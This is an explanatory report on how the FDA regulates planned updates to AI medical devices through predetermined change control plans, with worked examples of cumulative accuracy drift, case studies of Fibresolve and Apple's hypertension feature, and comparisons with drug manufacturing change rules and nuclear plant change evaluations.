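The FDA looks more carefully at plans for self-updating software and for versions adapted to particular hospitals or patients. It says automatic updates bring "an additional degree of complexity", and that its decisions will depend partly on its experience with such plans.

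Someone at the company can stop a manual update after seeing a strange result, but for automatic updates the maker has to build that judgement into the software beforehand. This is why the FDA suggests fixed boundaries. For instance, a maker might let the software adjust its alarm threshold only between two values the company has already tested.

For local versions, the maker has to say which local conditions justify a change. In the successful version of the ventilator example, the maker installs its retrained model only at the hospitals it applies to.

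Local versions are also harder to test. In the earlier example, a maker needed at least 600 emergencies to show that a retrained monitor had lost less than 3 points of sensitivity. A hospital with 100 such emergencies a year would take six years to collect them, by which time its patients and equipment might have changed. Having many versions also makes it more likely that a worse one will pass by chance. If a company made versions for 200 hospitals, and each was 3 points worse than the original, a test with a 5% error rate would still pass about ten of them.

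### How small losses add up

The FDA's advice to test each update against the original device, as well as the latest version, matters most over a long series of updates. For example, suppose the original monitor catches 90% of emergencies, and the plan allows each update to lose up to 3 points compared with the previous version only. The maker then releases ten updates, each 1 point worse than the last. If it can measure sensitivity exactly, every update passes, but the tenth catches only 80% of emergencies.

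| Update | Sensitivity | Loss against previous version | Loss against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 1 point, passes | 1 point, passes |
| 2 | 88% | 1 point, passes | 2 points, passes |
| 3 | 87% | 1 point, passes | 3 points, passes |
| 4 | 86% | 1 point, passes | 4 points, fails |
| 10 | 80% | 1 point, passes | 10 points, fails |

All ten updates pass when each is compared with the version before it, and the monitor ends up missing 200 emergencies in every 1,000 instead of 100. The fourth update fails if the comparison is with the original. The maker then has to keep the third version, and every later candidate must also detect at least 87% of emergencies.

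Real tests use samples, so they would stop the series sooner. If each version were tested on a separate sample of 5,000 emergencies and the measured losses matched the true ones, the second update would narrowly fail against the original, with a lower bound of about −3.03 points. All ten updates would still pass if each were compared only with the version before it.

Comparing each update with both the original and the previous version can still miss a large decline. If the first retraining raised sensitivity to 95%, later updates could lower it to 92%, then 89%, then 87%. No update would be more than 3 points below either the previous version or the original, but the last would be 8 points below the best version hospitals had. The FDA asks makers how they will compare an update with "previously validated versions", which could include the best one so far.

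An average can also hide a large loss in a small group. If patients with a rare condition account for 5% of emergencies, the model's sensitivity for them could fall from 90% to 50% while its overall sensitivity dropped by only 2 points. The update would pass unless the plan had a separate criterion for that group.

The cumulative part of the Impact Assessment covers how the listed changes work together. The maker writes it before making any changes, so it is a forecast. It could also miss repeated use of the same change, because a plan may list "retraining" once and the maker may retrain ten times. The comparison with the original device protects against that. The FDA also expects plans for testing the whole device after each change and the planned changes in aggregate.

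A new submission might reset the floor. Suppose the monitor has declined to 87% under its plan, and the maker files for an unrelated change. If the next plan treated the 87% version as the original, the floor would fall to 84%. The FDA does not say which version counts as the original after a new authorization. Reviewers would see the decline in the maker's summary of past updates and could insist on keeping the old floor.

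### Which version can a competitor copy?

The same kind of drift could spread between companies through the 510(k) route if each could use the last one's weakened product as its predicate. Section 515C(c) limits this by allowing competitors to use only the version from before any changes under the plan as a predicate.

Suppose Company A's tumour detector found 90% of tumours when the FDA cleared it, and changes made under its plan have since lowered that to 87%. Company B wants to sell a similar product, and in this example the FDA accepts a difference of up to 3 points. Section 515C(c) requires Company B's product to be compared with the 90% version, so it must find at least 87%. Without that rule, Company B could use the current version for comparison and would need to find only 84%, and a third company could then go lower still.

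Under the same rule, if Company A had improved its detector to 95%, Company B would still need to match only the 90% version, and could enter the market with a product well behind the one hospitals were using. Company B might also have trouble testing against the old version if Company A had replaced it everywhere. Officials at the January 2025 webinar pointed companies to the FDA's public 510(k) database, which usually has a summary of the cleared device.

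The restriction lasts until the changed device gets its own clearance. According to the FDA, once it clears a later 510(k) for a device that includes changes made under the company's plan, other companies can use that device as a predicate. Congress did not write this into section 515C(c), but it fits the wording, since the FDA has by then cleared the changed version. The FDA therefore gets to consider the device as a whole before other companies can rely on it, even if it does not re-examine each update.

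### Generative AI and foundation models

The FDA's examples are mostly programs that do one narrow job, such as sounding an alarm or flagging an image. Generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content, is harder to fit into a plan. The FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside advisers, to discuss the subject at its first meeting on November 20 and 21, 2024, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting* (2024).

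Some of these devices depend on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other companies build products on. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024) notes that such a model may not itself be a medical device and may change rapidly. The device maker may also know little about the model's training data. The FDA asked the committee how to evaluate a device under those conditions, including one that sends questions to a consumer AI service.

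The committee, whose advice does not bind the FDA, wanted makers to describe the foundation model's limits and known failures and to say whether it was locked. It suggested measuring how often the device made things up, how serious its errors were and whether its results were consistent when repeated. Members accepted that a maker using another company's model might struggle to provide some of this information. They thought monitoring after release would matter more in such cases, and called change control plans a useful framework for monitoring devices within and across hospitals.

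It is hard to see how a plan could cover changes that the device maker does not control. For example, a company's device might draft radiology reports using another firm's model over the internet. If the model's owner replaced it with a new version overnight, the device maker might not know how the training differed. It also could not follow its Modification Protocol, because it would have no chance to run its tests before doctors received reports from the new model.

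A contract that kept the old version available would let the device maker treat a move to the new version as a planned change, test it on the same cases and switch only if it passed. But if the model's owner later shut down the old version, the maker would have to switch by that date or withdraw its product, whatever the tests showed. Testing would also be harder than for the monitor, because a draft report can be wrong in many ways, some trivial and some dangerous, and the same scan may produce a different draft the next time. The plan would have to specify how many times to run each case, which errors count as serious and how many are acceptable.

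Around the time of the meeting, Hogan Lovells wrote that the FDA had not yet authorized any generative AI device, but its description of such devices confused generative AI with software that keeps learning in use. In the January 2025 webinar, an FDA official confirmed that the guidance on change control plans covers generative AI devices. When asked what validation data makers of these devices should provide, he said the guidance had no specific recommendations for them and advised makers to discuss their plans with the agency before applying.

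## How have device makers used these plans so far?

Few AI device makers have used a plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, searched FDA databases for AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025. They found 794, of which 43 had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The earliest plan was from the third quarter of 2023, more than a year before the FDA issued its final guidance.

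Two other groups counted differently. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, read the FDA's public summaries for 2024. The preprint *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* covers only radiology.

| Study | What it covers | AI devices with a plan | Share |
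|---|---|---|---|
| Dabek and colleagues | All fields, 2023–2025 | 43 of 794 | 5.4% |
| Almarie and colleagues | All fields, 2024 | 28 of 168 | 16.7% |
| Radiology review | Radiology, up to April 2026 | 34 of 1,080 submissions | 3.1% |

These figures cannot all be right. The 28 plans that Almarie and colleagues found for 2024 and the 22 that the radiology review found for 2025 add up to 50, which is more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years across all fields. The radiology review also found only 12 plans in all other years combined, whereas Almarie and colleagues counted 15 in radiology in 2024 alone.

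Inconsistent FDA records are probably part of the problem. For 9 of the 34 radiology devices, the reviewers had to resolve by hand a mismatch between the FDA's database and the device's summary. The groups may also have counted different sets of devices, since 794 over three years averages about 265 a year, well above 168. The 3.1% figure for radiology is low partly because the 1,080 submissions include devices from before these plans existed.

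On any of these counts, most makers sell their AI devices without a plan. Use is growing in radiology, where 22 of the 34 plans date from 2025. Radiology has the most plans because it has the most AI devices, but other fields may use plans at a higher rate. In the 2024 data, 15 of 125 radiology devices had a plan, compared with 4 of 10 in neurology and 3 of 5 in anaesthesiology, although with numbers that small the differences could easily be chance. Companies in nine countries had plans, and 17 of the 28 were American.

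Most devices with a plan do not use AI. The radiology review found 170 devices of all kinds with one, several times the number of AI devices with plans that Dabek and colleagues found.

### Why so few?

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and attribute it to unidentified barriers. They found that makers with different levels of experience could get a plan, so inexperience does not seem to be the main obstacle. Almarie and colleagues suspect that makers are still unsure what the FDA expects, and note that the rules are recent.

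In 2024 the median 510(k) device took 151 days from submission to clearance, so a maker that avoids one new submission through a plan gets its update to hospitals about five months sooner. But a maker that rarely makes significant changes has little to gain, and it has to design and defend its future tests before it knows whether it will need them. Some makers can also use a shorter route, the Special 510(k), which accounted for 20 of the 159 AI devices that the FDA cleared by 510(k) in 2024.

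### What Fibresolve's plan allows

Fibresolve, made by the California company Imvaria, is one of the few devices with both a published plan and a published update. It checks chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a lung-scarring disease that doctors find hard to tell apart from about 200 others. Lung specialists use it to help diagnose patients before resorting to a biopsy.

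The FDA authorized the original version through the De Novo route in 2024, with reservations. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the company tested the software on scans from 2005 to 2018, so the results might not hold for modern scanners. The FDA also objected that both of the company's measures of success favoured the device. The company compared the software's sensitivity with that of a panel of doctors who missed many cases because they were applying a strict rule, and it compared specificity (the share of patients without IPF whom the software correctly leaves unflagged) with a fixed value of 80%. The FDA still found a "small probable benefit" and required a further study with modern scans after release.

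Imvaria then applied to add a plan. The FDA (2025) cleared it on November 7, 2025, 130 days after receiving the application. The public summary lists three kinds of change:

- a new model architecture
- new training data
- extra inputs, which may include the patient's age, sex and lung function results, alongside the CT scan.

The first change is broad, because the company does not specify the new architecture and says only that advances in computer science may offer a better one. The summary describes nearly the same test for all three changes. The new version must be substantially equivalent to the previous one, by the same statistical standards as the original clearance, and at least non-inferior. The summary gives no non-inferiority margin, sample size or minimum sensitivity.

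Comparison with "the prior version" can let small losses build up, as in the earlier example of the monitor. Whether that happens here depends on what the "same standards" are, which an outsider cannot tell from the summary alone.

### How the company tested its update

The missing numbers appeared nearly nine months later in a journal article, *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), which describes a second version of Fibresolve. Joshua Reicher, Imvaria's chief executive, is a co-author. The new version adds a second model that uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath). If any of these is missing, the software uses the original model.

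The company ran both versions on the same 300 patients it had used to test the original, of whom 83 had IPF.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPF patients found, of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Other patients correctly not flagged, of 217 | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 easily met the non-inferiority margin of 10 points and would have met a margin of 3. The paper describes the improvement as modest and not statistically significant. In the 137 patients with thin-slice scans, the kind the device is meant for, version 2 found one more IPF patient than version 1.

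The margin is generous. For a device that finds 41% of cases, a 10-point margin rules out only the loss of about a quarter or more of the cases it finds. According to the paper, the margin was anchored to the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1, which was 31%. This method gives a company with weaker evidence for its original device a looser margin for its updates. If the original study had included four times as many IPF patients, the margin would have been about 5 points.

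Imvaria also used fixed thresholds, which were the stricter test. Each version's sensitivity had to be significantly above 30% and its specificity significantly above 80%. At a 5% error rate, a version has to find at least 33 of the 83 IPF patients to pass the sensitivity test. Version 1 found 34, so a later version that found 32 would fail, regardless of how it compared with the version before it. The fixed threshold therefore prevents the slow decline that a comparison with the prior version alone would allow.

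The test patients are a weaker point. Version 2 was tested on the same old scans that had worried the FDA in version 1, and the company already knew how version 1 had done on them. The paper responds that the new model was trained on different patients, and that running both versions on the same patients gives a fairer comparison and is far more efficient than a new clinical study for every revision. This is a reasonable way to check whether version 2 is worse than version 1, but it doesn't show whether either version works well on modern scans. The paper also accepts that this was not an independent validation. The test will become less reliable if Imvaria keeps using these 300 patients for later versions.

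Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that the FDA authorized the plan with the original device, but the FDA's summary of the 2025 clearance describes the plan as an update to that device.

### A plan for a consumer product

In September 2025 the FDA cleared Apple's Hypertension Notification Feature along with a predetermined change control plan (FDA, 2025). The software uses the Apple Watch's optical sensor to look for signs of high blood pressure over 30-day periods. Anyone aged 22 or over who is not pregnant and has not been diagnosed with high blood pressure can use it without a prescription. In Apple's clinical study, it alerted 41.2% of people who had high blood pressure and gave no alert to 92.3% of those who did not.

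About 31% of the people in the study had high blood pressure. Among 1,000 similar users, the software would correctly alert roughly 129, miss roughly 185 and wrongly alert roughly 53. If an update lowered specificity by one percentage point, about seven more would get a false alert. That is a small number for one clinic, but among a million users it would be nearly 7,000 people, and no specialist would review the result before they saw it. The acceptance criteria in a plan for a consumer product therefore deserve at least as much attention as those for a hospital device.

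The FDA's database entry for the feature shows only that it has an authorized plan, with a "Yes" in one field. To learn what a plan allows, readers have to look for the summary.

### What nobody outside the company can see

The three counts stop at authorization. They show how many plans the FDA has accepted and how well the summaries describe them, but not what makers did next. Public records do not show:

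- how many updates makers have released under their plans
- how many updates failed their tests, so that the maker kept the old version
- whether any maker has departed from its plan without telling the FDA
- whether devices with plans have become more accurate in use.

Makers keep the test results for updates made under these plans in their own files, and the FDA may see them only if it inspects the company or receives a later submission. Revised labelling can reveal an update, but someone would have to collect the old and new labels for each device. The Fibresolve update is known in detail because the company chose to publish it. Companies have less reason to publish articles about failed updates.

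It is too early to tell from recalls whether having a plan makes a recall more or less likely. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List*, a vendor's guide, cites a review of 691 AI devices in which makers eventually recalled 5.8%, mostly because of software. At that rate, the 43 devices with plans would have two or three recalls, which is too few to judge by, and most of these devices have been on sale for only a short time.

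Departures are also harder to define than the guidance suggests. The guidance treats deviations in general as violations, but in its letter to Imvaria, the FDA requires a new submission if a deviation leads to a major change in intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and the violation is failing to make that submission. A maker could therefore depart from its protocol, decide that the effect was not significant, and submit nothing, and the record of that decision would stay in its own files.

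### Thin summaries and weak baselines

Critics say the public learns too little about the plans. The radiology reviewers scored each plan's public documents against an eight-point list drawn from the FDA's guidance, and the scores ranged from 0 to 8 and averaged 5. Most of the planned changes they found were retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment, and improvements to the algorithm. Dabek and colleagues found that 90% of plans reported a list of changes, 83% a protocol, 74% a way of notifying users, and 72% an impact assessment, and that 72% reported all four.

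A summary can include all of this and still be of little use to a hospital. Fibresolve's summary lists the changes, reasons, tests and risks, but a hospital could not have learned from it how much worse an update was allowed to perform.

The FDA says makers should publish more than this, including the performance each change must reach. *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices* (Paulsen, 2024), a set of slides by an FDA official, adds that makers should also publish how users will learn of updates. These are recommendations, and a company might argue that its margin is a trade secret, though it is hard to see what a competitor would gain from the number. The radiology reviewers want the FDA to make standardized reporting a condition of authorization.

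Makers also differ in how they tell users about updates. Among devices with a notification plan, 70% told users through changes to the labelling or instructions, 33% through a message in the software, 30% through direct correspondence and 18% through release notes. A busy radiologist is much more likely to see a message on the screen than a revised manual.

Another criticism is that a plan may promise updates no worse than the original device when the evidence for that device is often thin. Of the 168 devices in the 2024 study, only 49 had summaries that gave both sensitivity and specificity, and only 26 gave the race or ethnicity of the patients. Hayes (2025), in *Study*, reports that clinical performance studies were available for 505 of 903 AI devices when the FDA cleared them. These figures cover AI devices in general, so devices with plans may have better evidence. Fibresolve's summary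 gives more detail than most, but 85.7% of its test patients were White.

The FDA knowingly accepted some of this weakness. It acknowledged that test data for an uncommon disease are hard to collect, so it asked for the extra study of Fibresolve. The FDA wants Imvaria to use the results to update the labelling. It would also make sense to add the study's patients to the test set for future updates, although that might require a revised plan.

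### Monitoring after release

In the radiology summaries, the reviewers found no measures for continuous monitoring and no thresholds for drift that would trigger retraining. The plans may still include them, since monitoring is not on Paulsen's list of things to publish and a maker may have described it in the confidential version. But a hospital cannot check from the summaries whether anyone is monitoring the device.

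Monitoring matters because the FDA's usual warning system, a database of adverse events, cannot capture gradual loss of performance, which is not a reportable event, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI after release. *AEGIS* also notes that makers generally lock their AI devices after authorization, so most of the risk today comes from patients and equipment changing around a fixed model. A device's performance can therefore decline even if its maker never uses its change control plan.

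The FDA agrees that monitoring is important and has some power to require it. When it authorized Sepsis ImmunoScore, software that estimates a patient's risk of a dangerous reaction to infection, it required devices of that type to have a plan for managing performance after release. For software that updates itself, Paulsen says the FDA would probably consider how the maker will monitor it across several hospitals. In November 2024, she said the FDA had not yet authorized any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive.

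### The joint principles and other countries

The FDA developed its approach alongside Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. In 2021 the three regulators published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices, the last of which is that makers should monitor their models in use and manage the risks of retraining. In 2023 they published separate principles for change control plans. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes the 2023 principles as requiring planned changes to be clearly defined and verifiable. These principles closely resemble the FDA's tests for what belongs in a plan, but they are guidance, and each country still needs its own legal route for accepting such plans.

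The same article calls the FDA's system the most developed model for other regulators to follow. The European Union also makes an exception for AI changes that a provider defines in advance, but it specifies less about what the definition must contain. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's document on these plans gives other countries a common starting point.

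## How can a drug maker change an approved drug?

Drug companies seldom change the molecule in an approved medicine, but they often change how they make it. They move production to another factory, switch suppliers or find a cleaner way to run a chemical reaction. eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* gives the current text of the FDA's rule for these changes, 21 CFR 314.70. An NDA, or new drug application, is a company's request for approval of a new medicine. The same rule covers generic drugs, and a parallel one covers vaccines and other biological products.

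The FDA has sorted manufacturing changes by risk since 1985. Congress wrote a test for these changes into law in 1997, and the FDA implemented it in *Supplements and Other Changes to an Approved Application* (2004).

### Sorting changes by risk

A company has to assess the effects of a manufacturing change before it sells the changed drug. How it tells the FDA depends on whether the change has a substantial, moderate or minimal potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency in ways that could affect safety or effectiveness. According to FDA's guide to the rule, *Changes to an Approved NDA or ANDA* (2004), strength includes how evenly the active ingredient is spread through a batch, purity concerns impurities and breakdown products, and potency includes how much of the drug the body absorbs.

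| Type of change | What the company files | When it can sell the changed drug | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Prior approval supplement | After the FDA approves it | A different formula; a new sterilization method |
| Moderate | 30-day supplement | 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the FDA objects | New packaging that does not affect the drug's quality |
| Moderate, in categories the FDA designates | Immediate supplement | As soon as the FDA receives it | An extra quality test; a stronger warning on the label |
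| Minor | Entry in the next annual report | At once | Removing a dye; replacing a machine with one of the same design |

If the FDA replies within the 30 days that a moderate change is really a major one, or that data are missing, the company has to hold the changed drug back. If the FDA does not reply, the company can start selling it. The FDA can still reject the supplement later and order the company to stop distributing the changed drug.

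The categories depend on what could go wrong, so good test results do not usually move a change into a less strict category. A new sterilization method is a major change even if every vial passes its tests. Bad results can move a change into a stricter category. If a process change that would normally need 30 days' notice produces a new breakdown product in the drug, the FDA recommends that the company seek prior approval, even if its own checks find no safety concern.

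A drug maker reports almost every change to the conditions in its approved application to the FDA, if only in an annual report. The maker of a 510(k) device, by contrast, files nothing for a change that it judges to be below the threshold for a new submission.

### Agreeing on the tests in advance

Under 314.70(e), a company can submit a comparability protocol, the closest drug equivalent of a PCCP. The protocol describes a type of manufacturing change, the tests the company will run, and the acceptance criteria for showing that the change has not harmed the drug. The company can include the protocol in its original application or add it later through a prior approval supplement.

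An approved comparability protocol can put a later change in a lighter reporting category. According to FDA's *Comparability Protocols for Postapproval Changes to the Chemistry, Manufacturing, and Controls Information* (2022), a change that would need prior approval typically drops to a 30-day or immediate supplement, and a moderate change to the annual report. The company can use the lighter category only if it carries out the protocol and meets every criterion in it.

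Unlike a device maker with a PCCP, the drug company still has to send the FDA its data each time it uses the protocol, so the FDA can see how often the company has used it and what the tests found. If the agreed category is the annual report, the data may arrive months after the changed drug goes on sale.

The FDA generally advises against protocols for:

- vague plans, such as "to modify the manufacturing process"
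- changes to products so hard to characterize that tests chosen in advance cannot show the effect
- changes that need a new study in animals or people
- changes that would alter what the label says about safety or efficacy
- a new supplier of the active ingredient that does not already supply one for an FDA-approved drug.

A company may still write a protocol for one of these changes to settle what data the FDA will want, but it will generally need prior approval to make the change.

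The company also has to do more than its routine quality tests. Those tests confirm that a batch is normal, but the FDA does not generally consider them enough to show the effect of a process change. It wants extra tests that describe the drug more fully, preferably with old and new material tested side by side. If the company will use a protocol repeatedly, the FDA wants it designed to prevent the drug's quality from drifting over time, and tells the company to re-examine the protocol before each use.

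Even if a change meets the listed criteria, the company must not distribute the product under the protocol if the change has an "unwanted, unintended, or unpredicted outcome" that affects quality. For example, a drug company that found an unexpected substance in its tablets could not distribute them under the protocol just because the protocol didn't mention it. The FDA's flowchart for device plans has no clear equivalent to this rule, which is why the bedside monitor that learned to predict instability is a hard case.

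Drug protocols allow small departures and edits more readily than device plans do. The FDA accepts minor deviations that do not affect the technical principles, the drug's quality or the reporting category, if the company explains them. A company can tighten an acceptance criterion and mention it in the annual report, or replace a test with an equally good one on 30 days' notice. Other edits generally need prior approval. Most edits to a device plan need a new marketing submission.

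### Which details count as changes

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes common technical guidelines for drug regulators. Its Q12 guideline, *Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2019), separates an application into "established conditions" and supportive information. Established conditions are the legally binding details needed to assure the drug's quality, and a company that changes one has to make a submission to the regulator. It can change supportive information without telling the regulator.

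The FDA's version of the guideline's annexes includes the example of a company blending powders for a tablet. The company needs prior approval to change the basic method of mixing, but only has to submit a low-level notice to use a different type of mixer. It can run the mixer at any speed from 10 to 20 revolutions per minute, for 15 to 25 minutes, but has to notify the regulator to change those ranges.

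A company that knows little about how its process affects the drug has to list many settings as established conditions, while one that understands the process well can list only the most important settings. If it also monitors production closely, it can commit mostly to results rather than settings.

ICH also describes a "post-approval change management protocol", which the FDA treats as another name for a comparability protocol. After the regulator approves the plan, the company runs the tests and reports the results under the agreed reporting category. One protocol can cover several products or factories if the risks are similar.

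### Adding a factory, with and without a protocol

Suppose a company makes the active ingredient for an ordinary tablet at one factory and wants to add a second, in case the first has to close. Without a protocol, it makes batches at the new factory, compares them with batches from the old one and checks the new factory's inspection history. If the FDA has inspected the new factory for this type of work and found it satisfactory, and the factory has not stopped that work for more than two years, the company files a 30-day supplement. If the FDA has never inspected the factory for this work, the company files a prior approval supplement and waits for approval.

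With a protocol, the company would have agreed on the evidence earlier, perhaps before it had chosen the factory. In a worked example in the Q12 annexes, the new factory has to make three consecutive batches that meet the approved specification, have an acceptable inspection record and use similar equipment. The chemical route, the impurities and the test methods must all stay the same. The company also has to start studying how well the ingredient keeps, but it can report the results after the new factory is in use. When it files, it shows that it has met the conditions and that its original risk assessment still holds.

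The protocol may not save any time in this case. The FDA says that moving work to a different factory generally requires at least a 30-day supplement, because the agency cannot judge a factory's condition years ahead. The company would have had to wait 30 days even without the protocol. The protocol still reduces the risk that the FDA will ask for different evidence after the company has paid for the new factory.

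The gain could be larger for a slow-release tablet, because moving its production normally needs prior approval. But the FDA expects evidence, usually from a study in people, that the body still absorbs the drug in the same way. A change that needs such a study is generally unsuitable for a protocol. The company can avoid the study if it has already shown that laboratory tests of how the tablet dissolves predict absorption.

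| Change | Without a protocol | With an approved protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Active ingredient for an ordinary tablet, satisfactory factory | 30-day supplement | Usually still a 30-day supplement |
| The same ingredient, factory never inspected for this work | Prior approval | Probably still prior approval |
| Slow-release tablet, satisfactory factory | Prior approval | Possibly a 30-day supplement, if no study in people is needed |
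| Protein drug, replacement machine of a different design but the same process | 30-day supplement | Typically the annual report |

Protocols therefore save the most time on changes that the FDA can judge from test results alone.

### How long reviews take

Published figures on drug changes are incomplete. *An Evaluation of US Food and Drug Administration's Program* examined HIV drugs that the FDA registered for use in poorer countries, which may not be typical of other drugs. Companies asked for 1,810 changes to 216 registered applications, or about eight each, and 79% of the requests concerned manufacturing. The FDA permitted 83% of the requests and denied 28. Its median review of a permitted manufacturing change took five months, and a quarter of these reviews took a year or more. Companies may have made some of the changes before the review ended, because they can make a moderate change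 while the FDA is still considering it.

Companies that sell worldwide face many reviews at once. In *Approaches to Design an Efficient, Predictable Global Post-approval Change Management System*, 18 large companies reported 146,550 approvals of changes that needed prior approval from 2019 to 2021. That is about 2,700 per company per year, although the total appears to count a change more than once if several countries approved it. An industry position paper, *Path Forward to Optimise Post-approval Change Management and Facilitate Continuous Supply*, cites a 2016 article for its estimate that one change takes three to five years to win approval everywhere. The paper's sponsors are trade associations that want lighter rules. The delay also comes from many regulators acting separately, so the estimate is weak evidence of how quickly the FDA works.

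### New uses and new molecules

A company that wants to sell its approved drug for a new disease needs prior approval, because a new indication changes the label. It must show with clinical evidence that the drug works for that disease. The manufacturing categories do not let it rely on laboratory tests instead. Another company can seek approval for a new use of an existing drug through its own application, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) describes as "requiring investigations".

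A new molecule needs a new application. Under the rule, the holder of a 505(b)(2) application, which relies partly on studies by others, cannot use a supplement to change the active ingredient, the route into the body or the form, such as from a tablet to an injection. It also cannot use a supplement to change the inactive ingredients if the new mixture needs a separate clinical study. It can use one to add a different strength.

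These limits follow from what the original trials tested. If a company makes the same molecule in a new factory, and the tablets release it in the same way, the trial results should still apply. The results may not apply to a different molecule. The company can therefore skip new trials after a manufacturing change only if it can show that the drug is still the same.

### What would make a retrained model the same?

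Drug makers can most easily show that a drug is still the same after a change when it is a small molecule, because a chemist can check that the structure is unchanged and measure the impurities. Even for these drugs, the FDA notes that "equivalent does not necessarily mean identical". Proteins are harder because a change in how a company grows the cells can alter the protein's structure, so the FDA asks for tests of both structure and function to show that the old and new versions are "analytically comparable". For the products that are hardest to characterize, the FDA may not accept a less strict reporting category.

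A retrained AI model would fail a test of identical structure, since retraining changes its weights. A company could still use such a test to confirm that it had copied an unchanged model correctly to new computers, which is roughly like moving a drug's production to a new factory.

A regulator could instead ask whether the company had used the same model design, training method and data. But companies usually retrain to add new data. Even if all three stayed the same, two training runs can produce models that behave differently, because training normally involves some randomness.

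The remaining option is to compare behaviour, but two models can behave very differently even if their test scores are close enough for a regulator to call them equivalent. Suppose an old and a new model each answer 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. If they have no wrong answers in common, they disagree on 200 questions. Two batches of a drug that pass the same tests contain the same molecule, so chemists have good reason to expect them to act alike in ways nobody tested. Equal scores give much less assurance about how two models will answer untested questions.

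A drug company that changes its factory hopes the drug will affect patients as it did before, whereas an AI developer usually retrains a model to change its behaviour. A test that requires the new version to match the old one would therefore reject successful updates as well as harmful ones.

Under a PCCP, a device maker avoids much of this problem by testing whether the device still performs its task. The maker can run a new model on stored scans, as Imvaria did with Fibresolve, while a drug company cannot give a new batch to patients from an old trial. Such testing works less well for a general-purpose model, which has no single task to test.

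Drug regulators have dealt with a small version of this question because some companies use statistical models to judge a drug's quality from many measurements at once. The quicker route for updating test methods in the Q12 annexes does not cover changes to these models. The FDA also says that "model maintenance" does not count as a change, so a company that refits its model to new measurements has to decide whether that is maintenance or a change.

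## How can a nuclear plant change without a licence amendment, and how do the three systems compare?

The owner of a nuclear plant keeps replacing pumps, valves and instruments for decades after the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the reactor. A rule that dates from 1962, 10 CFR 50.59, lets the company that holds the licence (the licensee) make most of these changes without asking the NRC first. The licensee checks each change, as it comes up, against a safety analysis that the NRC has already accepted, whereas a device maker lists its changes in advance in a PCCP.

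### The eight criteria

That analysis is in the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the equipment and procedures, the accidents the plant must withstand, and the calculations showing that it would. The licence also contains technical specifications, which are binding limits on how the licensee runs the plant.

The current rule, in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, covers changes to equipment and procedures in the safety analysis report, and tests that the report does not describe. Procedures count because the report may assume, for instance, that an operator will act within a certain time. The licensee can go ahead if the technical specifications stay the same and the change meets none of eight criteria. It needs a licence amendment, which the NRC has to approve, if the change would:

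1. make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent
2. make a malfunction of safety equipment in the report more than minimally more likely
3. increase the radiation dose from an accident in the report by more than a minimal amount
4. increase the radiation dose from a malfunction in the report by more than a minimal amount
5. create the possibility of a type of accident that the report does not cover
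6. create the possibility of a safety equipment malfunction with a result that the report does not cover
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the metal casing around the fuel
8. depart from a method of calculation that the report uses to establish the plant's design or safety.

Criteria 1 to 4 allow small increases in dangers the NRC has already considered, but criteria 5 and 6 have no such allowance. The NRC explained in the preamble to the current rule, *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), that a new type of accident counts only if it is credible, which excludes one that needs several independent failures. A new cause of a familiar accident does not count as a new type, although it may make that accident more frequent and so meet criterion 1.

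Criterion 8 prevents a licensee from using a more generous calculation to hide a real loss of safety. Suppose a change would raise the calculated accident dose from 50 to 90 units under the old method, but the dose after the change is only 45 when calculated with a new computer model. The licensee cannot claim an improvement by comparing 45 with 50. NRC staff concluded in 1997 that a licensee has to calculate the "before" and "after" figures with the same valid method. The company that changed the answer key for its ventilator software had a similar problem.

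The licensee may change part of a method if the results stay essentially the same or are conservative. It may also switch to another method if the NRC has approved that method for the intended use.

### From screening to inspection

Most licensees follow NEI 96-07, a guide by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. The NRC endorsed it in November 2000. The licensee first screens each proposed change by asking whether it affects what a piece of equipment is supposed to do in the plant's design, how the plant performs or controls that function, or an analysis showing that the function will work. If not, the licensee can proceed without considering the eight criteria.

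If the answer is yes, the licensee writes an evaluation of the change against all eight criteria. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Inspector General Report on San Onofre failure and CFR50.59* (2014), licensees did about 475 screenings and five evaluations per reactor each year. Only about one in 95 screened changes therefore reached a full evaluation, and the decision to screen a change out mattered as much as the evaluation.

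An evaluation determines only whether the NRC must approve the change. Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015) stress in an internal NRC review, *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, that the evaluation is not a final judgement of safety. A change that meets none of the criteria must still comply with the NRC's other rules, including those on design checks and quality assurance.

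The licensee must keep its written evaluation. It keeps records of changes to the plant itself until the licence ends, and records of procedure changes and tests for five years. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of each change and a summary of its evaluation. NRC inspectors also check a sample of each plant's decisions every three years.

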